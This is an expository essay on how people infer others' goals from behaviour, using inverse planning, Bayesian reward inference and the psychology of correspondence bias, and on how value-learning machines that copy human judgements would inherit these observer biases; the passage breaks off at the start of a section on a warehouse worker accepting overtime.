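# Biases in How People Infer Goals, and What a Machine Would Inherit by Copying Them

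## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and where an observer's bias enters

People work out what others want by watching what they do. A driver who sees a pedestrian slow down at the kerb, for example, may guess that she means to cross. Psychologists call this mentalizing, or theory of mind, which means attributing mental states such as goals, beliefs and preferences to someone in order to explain or predict their behaviour. The person who acts is the actor, and the person or machine that infers goals from the action is the observer. Human observers are quick and often right, but they also make recurring errors. Psychologists have spent more than half a century cataloguing these and debating which of them should count as errors.

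Engineers met the same problem when they found how hard it is to write down everything a machine should aim at. One alternative is a value learner, a system that estimates what people want from their behaviour, words or judgements and then acts on the estimate. Since people are the best mentalizers available, a designer might reasonably want the machine's attributions to match those of human observers, whether or not these are correct. This policy, called faithful reproduction, would copy people's errors along with their skill. How much harm a copied error does depends on where in the inference it occurs, so it helps to write the inference out.

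### Running a planner backwards

The usual way to write it out is inverse planning: the observer assumes that the actor plans fairly well and asks which goals would make the observed actions likely. The forward half is a model of choice. If *a* is an action and *g* a goal, then

P(a | g) ∝ exp(β · value of a under g)

Here the value of an action under a goal is how well the actor can expect to do, judged by that goal, if she takes the action now and carries on from there. Better actions get higher probability, but the actor may still choose worse ones. The number β sets how strongly value affects choice. At β = 0 the actor picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe this as the most popular model of noisy choice in work on inferring what people value. When an actor cares about many outcomes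 to different degrees, a reward function replaces the single goal and specifies numerically how much she values each outcome.

Bayes' rule turns the model round:

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) · P(g)

P(g) is the prior, how probable the observer thought each explanation was before seeing the behaviour. P(a | g) is the likelihood, how probable the behaviour would be if that explanation were true. The hypothesis space is the set of explanations the observer considers, and the result on the left is the posterior.

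Suppose a colleague leaves the office every morning at eleven, by the left door or the right. The bakery is two minutes away by the left door and four by the right, while the library is four minutes away by the left door and two by the right. Let value be minus the walking time in minutes, and let β be 1. Someone bound for the bakery then takes the left door with probability 0.88, and someone bound for the library takes it with probability 0.12. An observer who thought the two destinations equally likely, and who sees the colleague go left, should now be 88 per cent sure he is going to the bakery. If β were 0.1, she should be only 55 per cent sure. β therefore reflects how careful the observer thinks the colleague is, and a higher β leads her to infer more from the door he chooses.

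In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's own judgements look like this. Sixteen volunteers at MIT watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with three marked goals (A, B and C) and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. They were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of the goals. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was at that moment.

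The researchers compared the averaged ratings with four models. All four assumed noisy choice and applied Bayes' rule, but they differed in the goals they allowed. A model with one fixed goal per alien correlated with the human ratings at 0.82. One that allowed a single intermediate stop reached 0.93, and one that let the alien change goals reached 0.97. The fourth, a deliberately crude rule that the goal is probably whatever the alien last moved towards, reached 0.96.

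That last figure makes the 0.97 less impressive. The crude rule and the full model agree on most of the animations, so a high correlation there is weak evidence of which one people use. The cases where they disagree are better evidence. When the wall had a gap and the alien went round the wall anyway, people rated goal B less likely, since an alien heading for B would have taken the short cut. They still rated A nearly twice as likely as B even when the alien's latest moves fitted both equally, whereas the crude rule rated the two about equally likely. In a further experiment, 23 people saw an alien's past routes and predicted its route from a new starting point. A planning model with intermediate stops correlated with their predictions at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the crude rule. People do seem to infer goals by considering what an efficient traveller would have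 done.

Two features of the design matter for studying bias. The models assumed that the alien's beliefs matched the actual maze, as though it could see everything, and the instructions told the volunteers that the dot was an agent with a goal. Nobody had to work out what the alien knew or whether it wanted anything. The only correct answers about the dots' desires were the destinations that the experimenters had chosen when drawing the paths. The correlations measure agreement with human observers, which is the relevant test for a model meant to reproduce human judgements, but they don't show how accurate those judgements would be about real actors.

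A decade later, Jara-Ettinger's *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019) brought results of this kind together in a general proposal that human theory of mind is roughly inverse reinforcement learning performed on other people. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a system combines a model of the world with a reward function to produce a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the world model and the reward function from observed actions. For example, a man whose friend doesn't turn up at a café might consider whether she lost track of time or has the wrong day, then remember that the café has a second branch beside her office and conclude that she is probably there.

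Jara-Ettinger acknowledged that the models fit human reasoning poorly in places. They assume that all actors turn beliefs and desires into action in the same way, whereas people know that one friend is scatterbrained and another impatient. The models also need a complete description of what the actor believes. People seem to avoid this work by assuming that others share most of their beliefs and tracking only the differences. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) still presents the framework, Bayesian inverse planning over goals and beliefs, as the way computational work formalizes theory of mind.

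### Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

All of this assumes that the actor plans fairly well. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an observer cannot drop this assumption and learn how well people plan from behaviour alone.

They split a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's competence and all her biases. An observer sees only what the two produce together. Suppose a woman takes tea rather than coffee every morning. Here are two accounts of her:

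- She values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and her planner picks the option with the highest value.
- She values tea at −1 and coffee at 0, and her planner picks the option with the lowest value.

Both accounts predict that she will choose tea every morning, but a machine that accepts the wrong one will spend years bringing her the drink she likes less. A third account is that she values nothing and her planner outputs "tea" regardless. Observing more mornings does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state, and even then, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the observed behaviour. Whatever policy the machine adopts, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

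Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that an observer cannot rule out the perverse second account of the tea drinker by preferring simpler explanations. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Two changes of sign turn the sane account into the perverse one and add almost nothing to the program, so an observer who relies on simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. The empty accounts, such as the one in which the woman values nothing, are among the simplest. The account that people would endorse is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each human bias is and when it operates. They argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. But the sign-flip argument needs few assumptions, and it is enough to show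 that simplicity alone cannot identify the right account.

Some assumption about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as planning well, has to come from outside the data. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must already have some, since people judge each other's wishes and lapses all the time and often agree. Human theory of mind is therefore an obvious candidate for supplying them, especially if human attributions partly define what a motive is. But judgements about what is rational vary between and within cultures, and a person may change her mind when someone argues with her. A machine that copied human theory of mind would also copy its biases.

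### Biased actors and biased observers

"Human bias" can refer to a bias in the person acting or in the person observing them. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict what people will do given their goals and beliefs, from inverse models, which infer goals and beliefs from actions. People also use inverse models to understand each other. Impatience, overconfidence and fear of losses distort an actor's choices, so they belong in a forward model. An observer's bias distorts the inverse model, and can lead the observer to infer the wrong goal even when the actor chooses perfectly.

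Most research on value learning has been about biased actors. Chan and colleagues simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, then tried to recover their reward functions. In one grid world, a short-sighted walker heads for a small nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond the few steps she looks ahead. A learner that assumes she chooses rationally with some noise infers that she values the two rewards about equally. In some cases, such errors were so bad that the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

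When the observer had the right model of the flaw, the result reversed, and flawed drivers revealed more about what they wanted. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so their driving revealed almost nothing about the preference. Short-sighted drivers who badly wanted speed tried to overtake and went off the road, while the other short-sighted drivers merged. The researchers' measure of information gained about the reward was 0.696 for drivers who looked three steps ahead and 0.004 for those who looked seven steps ahead. These were simulated people, each with a single known flaw, unlike real people. Still, the result shows that an actor's bias is a fact about the actor, which a good observer represents and can even use to infer the actor's goals.

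An observer's own bias distorts her inferences about another person's goals and, unlike the bias of the person she is observing, doesn't help her infer them. Both kinds can be present in the same case, as when an observer mistakes a choice a man made out of impatience for his settled preference. Correspondence bias, egocentric projection, false consensus and promiscuous teleology are all biases of observers.

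Biases in how people infer goals can reach a machine by several routes. A designer may build a model of human judgement by hand, as Baker and colleagues did, and the machine then inherits the designer's assumptions and whatever biases the model picked up from being fitted to human ratings. Another route is through labels. A rater who marks the more helpful of two chatbot answers must first guess what the user wanted, and a system trained on many such labels learns the raters' habits of guessing. The third route is text, because language models learn largely from human writing, and novels, advice columns and office emails are full of people explaining why others did things.

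Language models are already used to infer goals in this way. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot work on a construction that each sees from a different side, and the robot has to infer which target the person has in mind. For every candidate target, a language model generates the actions a person would plausibly take, and a second module scores how well these match what the person did. The scores serve as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The account of how people behave under each goal therefore comes from the language model rather than being written by hand, and it includes whatever the model has absorbed from people's descriptions of one another.

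### Where the four biases sit

To place the biases, the formula needs two things that the maze experiment held fixed: what the actor believes (*b*), and the situation (*s*), meaning the outside pressure or constraint under which she acts. The inference becomes

P(g | a, s) ∝ P(g) · Σ_b P(a | g, b, s) · P(b | s)

The observer multiplies the prior probability of the goal by a sum over the things the actor might believe. Each term in the sum is how likely the action would be, given that goal, belief and situation, multiplied by how likely she is to hold that belief in that situation.

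The sum over beliefs is needed because quite different pairs of belief and desire can lead to the same action. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If one shopper in ten wants anchovies, the rest want tuna, and anyone misreads a can one time in twenty (all invented numbers), the chance that Ben wanted tuna is about a third. If the observer knows that Ben can't stand anchovies, and lowers the prior probability that he wants them to one in a hundred, that chance rises to 84 per cent and a mistake becomes the best explanation.

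Correspondence bias is the tendency to infer a matching disposition (a lasting feature of the actor, such as a preference or trait) from behaviour that the situation explains. An observer with this bias gives the situation, *s*, too little weight in P(a | g, b, s), so the action looks more like a free choice than it was.

Egocentric projection is assuming that a particular person shares one's own knowledge, viewpoint or feelings. It distorts P(b | s). For example, an observer who knows which can holds the tuna finds it hard to believe that Ben did not know.

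False consensus is the tendency of people to think their own choices and opinions are more common than people who chose differently think they are. This bias enters through the prior P(g). For example, anchovy lovers start with a higher estimate of how many shoppers want anchovies than anchovy haters do.

Promiscuous teleology is explaining things and events by a purpose they don't have. In the formula, this bias corresponds to leaving "no goal" out of the hypothesis space, so every *g* the observer considers is a goal.

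Assigning each bias to a part of the formula is an aid to analysis, not an established theory. Psychologists described the four biases in separate literatures, mostly without such a formula in mind, and some of the assignments are debatable. Projected feelings, for instance, fit less well under *b* than projected knowledge does. Correspondence bias could be recast as a prior belief that people have strong dispositions. Someone prone to teleology may have "no goal" on the list after all, but give it a very low probability. The assignments matter because new evidence affects errors in different parts of the formula differently.

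### Which errors fade with data

Errors in an observer's prior usually shrink with more data, but errors in the likelihood may not, and no amount of data can recover a hypothesis the observer left out. The example of the colleague at the office door can illustrate all three problems.

Suppose he really is going to the bakery, but the observer starts out thinking that only one colleague in ten would. Each morning she sees him leave by the left door. Her probability for the bakery rises to 45 per cent after one morning, 86 after two and above 99.9 after five, so her bad prior delays the right conclusion by only a few days. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) sets out the theory behind this. In well-behaved models with finitely many parameters, if one setting of the parameters matches the truth, the posterior converges on it. With infinitely many parameters, it converges in some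 cases and not in others. In practice, the evidence must also accumulate about the same person, or about people who share the goal. A value learner that sees each user for a single request has only the equivalent of one morning's evidence, which is too little to correct a skewed prior.

Suppose the right door is locked, and he is going to the library by the only way out. An observer who takes the lock into account learns nothing from seeing him go left, so if she began at fifty-fifty she stays there. After the first morning, an observer who overlooks the lock is 88 per cent sure he is going to the bakery. After the fifth she is more than 99.99 per cent sure, because she interprets each new observation with the same faulty likelihood. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that a learner whose model excludes the truth settles near whichever available hypothesis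 comes closest to predicting the data, which can be far from the right goal. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines learners that are wrong about which options a person had, which is a mistake about *s*. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the learner thinks she had, judged by her true reward function, so the learner updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

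Nobody will ever have a perfect likelihood, so it matters how much a small error in it can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions vary continuously, the distortion can be large. One can always construct a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. This case is contrived, because the person has to deviate at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Under a smoothness condition, roughly that raising the reward for an option never makes a person who already prefers it switch away, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model. So a slightly wrong likelihood normally gives a slightly wrong answer. A better model of the person tightens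 this bound, but the number of observations does not appear in it. The bound is least reassuring when the model's error is large, and the biases that enter through the likelihood are large, systematic misjudgements of the person or her circumstances.

To illustrate a missing hypothesis, suppose that the colleague has no destination. He wants some air and takes whichever door is nearer when he looks up. Over ten mornings he goes left six times and right four, about what a coin would give. An observer who has only the bakery and the library on her list, with β still at 1, ends up 98 per cent sure of the bakery. The pattern is about ten times more probable if he has no destination than if he is going to the bakery, but that hypothesis is not on her list, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot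 Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) finds the same weakness in robots that learn from demonstrations. Even robots that carefully track their uncertainty compare their hypotheses without checking whether any of them is correct. The paper proposes that the robot measure how well its best hypothesis explains the person's input, and learn less from that input when the fit is poor.

The remedy can fail if the observer is also free to revise β, her estimate of how carefully the colleague chooses. If she lowers it to about 0.2, "a careless man on his way to the bakery" fits the ten mornings slightly better than a coin does, and she loses the poor fit that should have warned her. Something similar happened in the maze experiment. The model that did not allow for a change of mind matched people's ratings best with β at 0.5, against 2.0 for the model that did, because it could account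 for a detour only by treating the alien as erratic.

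## Correspondence bias: the experiments, and whether it is an error

An observer who overlooks the locked door and decides after five mornings that her colleague is fond of the bakery shows correspondence bias. Social psychologists have documented similar cases since the 1960s, and most of them consider the bias an error. A minority argue that the classic experiments judged people by the wrong standard, and that much of the supposed bias is sound reasoning about a world in which situations rarely force anyone to do anything.

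### The classic experiments

Edward Jones and Victor Harris found the bias unexpectedly in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), when they set out to confirm that people infer an attitude from an action only if the actor had a choice. University students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by a fellow student. The experimenters told some readers that the writer had picked the side, and others that someone in authority had assigned it. Each reader answered ten seven-point questions about the writer's real opinion. The answers added up to a score between 10 (most anti-Castro) and 70 (most pro-Castro), with a midpoint of 40.

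When the writer had chosen the side, the mean rating was 59.6 for a pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for an anti-Castro one. Jones and Harris thought the two ratings should be the same when the writer had no choice, but they were 44.1 and 22.9. Assigning the side halved the gap between the ratings, from 42 points to 21, but readers still treated an assigned essay as evidence of what its writer believed. Dozens of replications followed, and according to *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995), they ruled out the more obvious flaws, such as readers misunderstanding the instructions.

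Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz found something similar for ability in *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes* (1977). They drew lots to assign the roles of quizmaster and contestant in a mock game show. The quizmasters wrote questions from their own stock of obscure knowledge, and the contestants missed most of them. Observers rated the quizmasters as more knowledgeable, although most contestants could have stumped the quizmasters just as easily if their roles had been reversed.

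In *On Cognitive Busyness* (1988), Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull showed observers a silent video of a woman who looked nervous while talking to a stranger. Some observers saw subtitles listing embarrassing topics of conversation, such as her sexual fantasies, and others saw subtitles listing dull ones, such as her hobbies. Almost anyone would fidget while describing sexual fantasies to a stranger, so fidgeting there reveals less about a person's temperament. Observers who only had to watch the video took this into account, and rated her as a less anxious person when the topics were embarrassing. Observers who also had to memorize the topics did not, even though they were rehearsing the information they needed.

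### Four routes to the same mistake

Gilbert and Malone argued that psychologists had failed to agree on the cause of correspondence bias because several different errors produce it. In their account, an observer perceives the situation, forms an expectation of how people behave in it, perceives what the actor does, and compares the two. If the behaviour goes beyond what she expected, she infers a disposition. An error at any of these steps can lead her to infer a disposition the actor doesn't have.

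*Lack of awareness* is a failure at the first step, where *s* is missing or wrong. An observer cannot see a norm, a parent's threat or a coach's instructions in the behaviour itself. Gilbert and Malone place the quizmaster study in this category, since observers saw the contestants' wrong answers but did not clearly see the handicap behind them. Even an observer who sees the situation may not see it as the actor does. A senator who gives a speech for abortion rights to a women's organization may only be pleasing her audience. If she mistakenly thinks she is addressing Catholic priests, the same speech shows conviction. An observer who assumes she knows who her audience is has misjudged her beliefs, *b*, and in such cases correspondence bias overlaps with egocentric projection.

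An observer may know the situation and still have *unrealistic expectations* of what people do in it, which makes her likelihood, P(a | g, b, s), wrong. People often judge what anyone would do by imagining what they would do themselves, and they are not good at predicting their own behavior. Steven Sherman (1980) asked students whether they would write an essay against their own views if an experimenter requested it, and nearly three quarters predicted that they would refuse. When he actually made such a request of students, about two thirds complied. Someone who expects most people to refuse will take compliance as a sign that the writer believes the essay.

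*Inflated categorization* affects the perception of the behaviour, *a*. In an earlier silent-film experiment, Snyder and Frankel (1976) told observers that a young woman was answering questions about either sex or politics. Observers who learned the topic after the film correctly allowed for it, and thought her less anxious by nature if the topic had been sex. Those who learned it before the film thought her more anxious by nature if the topic was sex. Knowing the topic beforehand made their judgement worse because they expected a woman talking about sex to be nervous, and so saw more nervousness in the same ambiguous movements than they then attributed to the topic.

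The busy observers of 1988 illustrate *incomplete correction*. They understood the situation and had a reasonable idea of its effect, but they didn't fully adjust for it. On this account, people infer a disposition quickly and with little effort, then correct it for the situation, which takes attention. But the order can reverse. Krull (1993) found that observers who wanted to know how embarrassing the topic was, rather than what the woman was like, started with the situation. When he kept them busy, they failed to correct for her temperament and attributed too much of her behavior to the topic.

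None of this shows how often people make the mistake in ordinary life. Gilbert and Malone point out that social psychologists deliberately build situations whose power people will underestimate, because those produce surprising results. People overestimate the power of other situations. In a 1958 experiment by Strickland, for example, participants overestimated how much a supervisor's monitoring caused an employee's honest work, and so underestimated the employee's honesty. Underestimating a situation also doesn't always lead people to infer a disposition that isn't there. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what seemed to be severe electric shocks. Most people wrongly expect participants to defy the experimenter, so they see nothing remarkable in the few who did and miss a disposition that those few really had.

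### The Bayesian reply

Jones and Harris assumed that readers should infer nothing about a writer's opinion from a compulsory essay. In *When One Cause Casts Doubt on Another* (1995), Michael Morris and Richard Larrick showed that this is correct only if everyone given the assignment would write the essay.

Suppose that half the students in a class support Castro and an instructor tells all of them to write in his favour. If everyone obeys, supporters write half the essays, and a reader can't learn from an essay whether its author supports Castro. If 85 per cent obey and only opponents refuse, supporters write 50 of every 85 essays, and the reader should be 59 per cent sure that the author supports Castro. If only 67 per cent obey, she should be 75 per cent sure.

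Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro experiment and asked participants how people would respond to the instruction. On average, they assumed 85 per cent would comply, whereas Sherman had found that about 67 per cent complied when told to write an essay backing a controversial school policy. The two essays were different, but if the rate for the Castro essay is close to Sherman's, the participants overestimated how coercive the assignment was and should have inferred more about the writer than their assumptions justified. Their ratings of the writer's attitude were consistent with the probabilities they gave. Sherman's students had expected to refuse and so underestimated compliance, perhaps because he asked them about themselves.

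Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, extended the argument to attitudes and pressures that vary in strength. If *p* is the probability that someone performs an act, their model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = s + d

where *s* is the push from the situation and *d* the push from the person's disposition. The left side is the log-odds of the act. It is zero when the act is as likely as not, and positive when the act is more likely than that. Take a museum with a donation jar. With nobody watching (s = 0), a visitor whose generosity is d = 1 gives 73 per cent of the time. If a watchful guide raises the figure to 92 per cent, the guide's presence is worth about 1.5.

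The observer infers generosity from a gift by applying Bayes' rule to this equation. Suppose that visitors' *d* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A gift with nobody watching raises the best estimate of the giver's *d* to about 0.4, the level of someone who gives 60 per cent of the time unprompted. If the situation strongly discouraged giving (*s* = −3), the estimate rises to roughly 0.8. If a guide has just pleaded that the museum will close without donations (*s* = 3), it rises to less than 0.1. The observer should therefore sometimes discount a gift heavily because of the situation, but never completely, because a few people would still have given nothing.

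For the Castro experiment, Walker and colleagues assumed that a perfectly neutral student would comply with an assignment 88 per cent of the time (s = 2). The model then reproduced the human pattern, with a large gap between the two essays when the writer had a choice and a smaller one when the writer had none. The second gap would nearly vanish only if more than 98 per cent complied. Walker, Smith and Vul had explained in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world* (2015) that a pro-Castro essay written to order at least shows that its author did not dislike Castro enough to refuse, though this can be quite weak evidence. They supposed that readers believed about 70 per cent of people opposed Castro. With 85 per cent compliance, as in the simple classroom example, the essay should raise a reader's confidence that its author supports Castro only from 30 to 35 per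 cent.

Two older experiments support the reply. Jones and three colleagues (1971) varied how forcefully an essay argued about legalizing marijuana. When readers believed that the writer had been required to argue for legalization and the case was weak, they inferred that the writer opposed it, which they could not have done without taking the assignment into account.

The other experiment, by George Quattrone (1982), reversed the Castro design. His readers knew the writer's opinion and had to judge how much pressure the experimenters had applied, on a scale from −15 to 15. Even when the writer already agreed with the essay, readers inferred some pressure towards its position. Ross had proposed that people generally underrate situations and overrate dispositions, which he called the fundamental attribution error. If he were right, Quattrone's readers should have attributed the essay to the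 writer's known opinion. The equation predicts their inference because *s* and *d* play the same role in it. When one is known but doesn't determine the act, the act is evidence about the other.

Quattrone's result counts against a general preference for dispositions, but incomplete correction can explain it. Krull's busy observers also leaned towards the situation when the situation was what they wanted to know about. Someone who always under-corrects for whichever cause she already knows would produce both the Castro result and Quattrone's, and so would a perfect Bayesian. Distinguishing the two requires testing whether people infer the right amount, which Walker and colleagues did not try to do. The original experimenters had not recorded how strong readers thought the pressures were, so there were no measured values to put into the model. Almost any plausible value of *s* yields some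 inference to disposition, so the model can easily match the human pattern.

Morris and Larrick also concede that a theorist could fit a rational model to nearly any set of attributions by assuming that people underestimate situations, but this would only restate correspondence bias "in probabilistic jargon". They believe their own model avoids the problem because its pattern comes from the structure of the equation, though they allow that people may misjudge particular kinds of pressure. Their consistency check tests only whether people reason soundly from their estimates, not whether the estimates are right. An observer who reasons faultlessly but whose *s* is too low will still credit people with attitudes they don't have.

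Walker and Vul (2021) tested more than consistency by having different people make the estimates and the judgements. One group guessed how many people could toss a coin into various targets, from a shot glass to a paddling pool. A second group watched throws and judged the throwers' skill, and their judgements agreed with what the model predicted from the first group's guesses. But nobody had counted how many people could actually make each throw.

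*Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts* (Forsyth, 2004) gives the best indication of how large the bias is for attitudes. Forsyth asked 221 students what share of their fellow students favoured or opposed seat belts, then gave them an essay on the subject. When the writer had been assigned to argue for seat belts, the popular side, readers put the chance that the writer favoured them at 66.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for students in general, a difference small enough to be chance. When the writer had been assigned to argue against seat belts, readers put the chance that the writer opposed them at 54 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for students in general.

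By the same arithmetic as in the Castro classroom, a jump from 26 to 54 is right only if fewer than half of all students would write an essay against seat belts when told to. If Sherman's figure of 67 per cent applied, the answer should have been at most 39. This suggests that readers inferred too much, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody measured compliance for that essay. The readers also doubted that the writer had no choice at all, rating the writer's freedom at 3.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.3 when the writer had been free to choose.

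### Tests with a known right answer

A fair test needs a task in which both the experimenter and the observer know how much the situation contributed. Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, point out that the quizmaster study doesn't meet this requirement. Each observer saw one quizmaster and one contestant, and didn't know how contestants usually did. If a contestant had missed ten easy questions, it would have been reasonable to rate her knowledge lower. Since roles were assigned at random, quizmasters and contestants should have received equal ratings when averaged over many pairs, so the observers as a group were wrong. But this may be because they lacked information rather than because they misused it.

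Swift and colleagues therefore turned to school grades, where the correction is simple subtraction. They recruited 23 admissions staff at a selective American university, who had on average more than five years' experience. The staff played the admissions committee of a business school, with nine fictional applicants and four places. The instructions stated that the applicants' colleges were similar in quality and selectivity. The colleges differed in how generously they graded, with averages of about 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6 on the American four-point scale. Each applicant was 0.3 points below the college average, level with it, or 0.3 above, and the application said so. The staff admitted these percentages:

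| College's average grade | Applicant 0.3 below average | Applicant at average | Applicant 0.3 above average | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (strict) | 0 | 9 | 26 | 12 |
| 3.0 | 4 | 57 | 87 | 49 |
| 3.6 (lenient) | 30 | 91 | 96 | 72 |

If the staff had fully corrected for grading, the three rows would be the same. But a below-average student from a lenient college had a slightly better chance than an above-average student from a strict one. The staff seem to have known the principle, since they said afterwards that a college's average mattered about as much as the applicant's own grades. Perhaps some ignored the instruction and assumed from experience that colleges with higher grades have better students.

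That explanation doesn't carry over easily to a second experiment, with 129 executives who averaged 18 years of work and 14 promotion decisions. They rated the performance of twelve airport managers from the share of flights that left on time. Half the managers had taken over airports where about 85 per cent of flights left on time, and the other half airports where 70 per cent did. Managers who kept a more punctual airport at its old level scored 4.79 out of 7, while those who did the same at a less punctual one scored 4.25.

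The fact that an airport is harder to improve when it already runs well does not explain this difference, because the managers in this comparison had made no improvement. When managers let punctuality slip by five points, those at the good airports still got the higher rating, 3.54 against 3.09, although they had increased the number of late flights by a third and the others by only a sixth.

A third experiment assigned favourable situations at random, so participants had no reason to treat them as a sign of ability. Participants saw how six contestants had done at guessing people's weights, and picked three to bet on for a second round. Three contestants, chosen at random, had their first-round guesses counted as correct only if they were within 4 pounds of the true weight, while the other three had a margin of 30 pounds. Participants knew this and could see every guess, yet 81 per cent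 of their picks were contestants with the generous margin. The mistake made little difference to their results, as their picks averaged 3.56 correct answers out of ten in the second round, compared with 3.67 for the three most accurate contestants.

Real admissions showed the same tendency. In records from four American business schools, covering more than 17,000 applicants in the main analysis, an extra 0.17 points on a college's average grade raised an applicant's odds of moving up a step, from rejection to the waiting list or from the waiting list to admission, by 31 per cent. The analysis allowed for test scores, college reputation and the applicant's standing among classmates. However, lenient colleges may have some other merit, or admissions offices may not have known the average grades. The experiments avoided both problems, but most of the decisions in them were hypothetical, unlike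 the admissions decisions.

### Who makes the mistake

Bauman and Skitka (2010) found correspondence bias in a majority of American adults, across demographic groups, but many people don't show it. *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Neglect of External Demands scale to measure how prone each person is to the bias. Its ten items are modelled on the classic experiments. In one, a struggling freelance writer gets her first paid job, and the magazine assigns her an article supporting the election of a Senator Smith. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how confident they are that she supports him. People who score high on one item tend to score high on the rest (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.83), and scores taken three weeks apart correlated at 0.73.

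A Bayesian could defend a middling answer to the item about the freelance writer, since some writers would turn the job down. A high score is therefore not an error in itself, and the scale is informative mainly for what it predicts. In one study, 205 people judged the airport managers from Swift's experiment. Higher scorers gave more weight to the raw punctuality figure and less to how it compared with the airport's past. In another, 201 people chose between two funds for investing a real dollar. One had lost money but beaten a falling market, while the other had made money but lagged a rising one. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of choosing the fund that had lagged by about 75 per cent.

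Scopelliti and colleagues also gave 130 mock jurors the summary of an assault trial. For some, it included a confession that the defendant had made under hours of pressure and later withdrawn. The confession made jurors who scored high on the scale more inclined to convict. It made low scorers less inclined to convict than if there had been no confession, which looks like over-correction. The trait is not just low ability, since scores correlated at only about −0.12 with results on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and at −0.31 with a test of whether people check their first intuitions.

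The last study in the series tested a remedy by having another 306 people compare the same two funds and giving half of them a table of each fund's return, the market's return and the difference. Without the table, people who scored one standard deviation above the mean rated the worse fund's manager 0.88 points higher on a five-point scale. With it, they rated the better fund's manager 0.30 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Low scorers preferred the better fund by about 0.8 points with or without the table. Everyone already had the market figures, so the table added only the subtraction and a clearer layout. For these people at least, the difficulty was in making the correction, and having it made for them was enough to remove the bias.

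The bias also varies across cultures. In work reviewed by Scopelliti and colleagues, Joan Miller (1984) found that adults in the United States explained behaviour more by dispositions, and adults in India more by situations. Young children in the two countries did not differ in this way. In later experiments with the essay design, Japanese readers showed a weaker bias than Americans when the essay revealed little about its writer, and Korean readers did when the experimenters made the constraint more obvious. Lieberman and colleagues (2005) found that the quick first inference to a disposition was much the same across cultures, and traced the differences mostly to the correction that follows it. Readers may also start from different estimates of the pressure on the writer. Forsyth notes that, in the comparison with Japan, American readers thought the writer was less constrained than Japanese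 readers did.

### What survives as error

The Bayesian reply correctly rejects the standard that Jones and Harris used. It is correct to draw some conclusion about a writer from an essay written to order, so the gap of 21 points does not by itself show that anyone reasoned badly. But in studies where researchers knew how strong the situation was, people usually corrected for it too little. The busy observers' judgments of the nervous woman are also hard to defend. Walker and colleagues left studies of mental load out of their model because, they argued, such studies presuppose the bias rather than demonstrate it. But busy and idle observers saw the same video with the same subtitles and reached different conclusions, so at least one group was wrong.

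The size of the error varies widely. If evaluators ignored the situation completely, a tenth of a grade point gained from lenient marking would help an applicant as much as a tenth gained by outdoing classmates. It helped about as much in the business schools' records and roughly half as much in the admissions experiment. The executives erred far less. A point of punctuality due to the airport helped a manager only about a seventh as much as a point of improvement. These fractions are rough, partly because admission rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, but they show that people who neglect the situation seldom do so completely when they have the relevant figures in front of them.

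Almost all of this evidence concerns ability. With grades, punctuality and investment returns, the observer has a number for the situation's effect and can subtract it. Such a number is rarely available for attitudes and preferences, which a value learner has to infer. The strongest sign of over-inference about these is still the jump from 26 to 54 per cent in Forsyth's experiment. To settle whether that jump was too large, someone would have to count how many students write against seat belts when told to.

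## What correspondence bias does to an inferred preference

When a warehouse worker agrees to stay late, the shift records show that he agreed but not how much his manager pressured him. A value learner has to estimate that pressure, and any error in the estimate causes an error in what it infers he wants.

### A worker who accepts overtime

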